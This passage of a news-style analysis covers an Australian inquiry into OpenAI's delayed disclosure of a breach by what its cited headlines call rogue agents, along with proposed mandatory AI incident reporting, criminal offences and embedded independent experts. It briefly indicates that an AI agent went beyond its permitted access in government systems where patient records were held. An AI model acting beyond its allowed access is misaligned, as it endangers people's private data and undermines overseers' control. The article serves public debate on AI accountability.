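OpenAI sent its email twelve weeks after the breach, but the government was responsible for the nine days after that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing, and Kwon apologised on the company's behalf, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

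Kwon answered the kind of question that only a person can. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he accepted that this was a mistake. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that OpenAI did not contact ministers because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter. He also told the inquiry that OpenAI had since alerted the state government of New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. If so, being questioned, or the prospect of it, may have led the company to report faster.

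But nobody could have questioned OpenAI about a breach they hadn't heard of. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known without the company's email. The email's assurance that the agent had not read patients' records also came from OpenAI's own review.

OpenAI has faced few formal consequences. Australian police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach but did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and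 Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Accepting it created no duty to report and set no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

The review also proposed considering a new offence for companies that develop a harmful model and don't take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Such an offence would let a court judge the developer's precautions without having to decide what the agent intended.

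Penalties could also discourage developers from looking for breaches or admitting them. HeadTopics reports that companies that come forward quickly are expected to get some protection, which would reduce that risk. The parliamentary committee also proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts would report incidents themselves, so the government would depend less on developers to disclose them.
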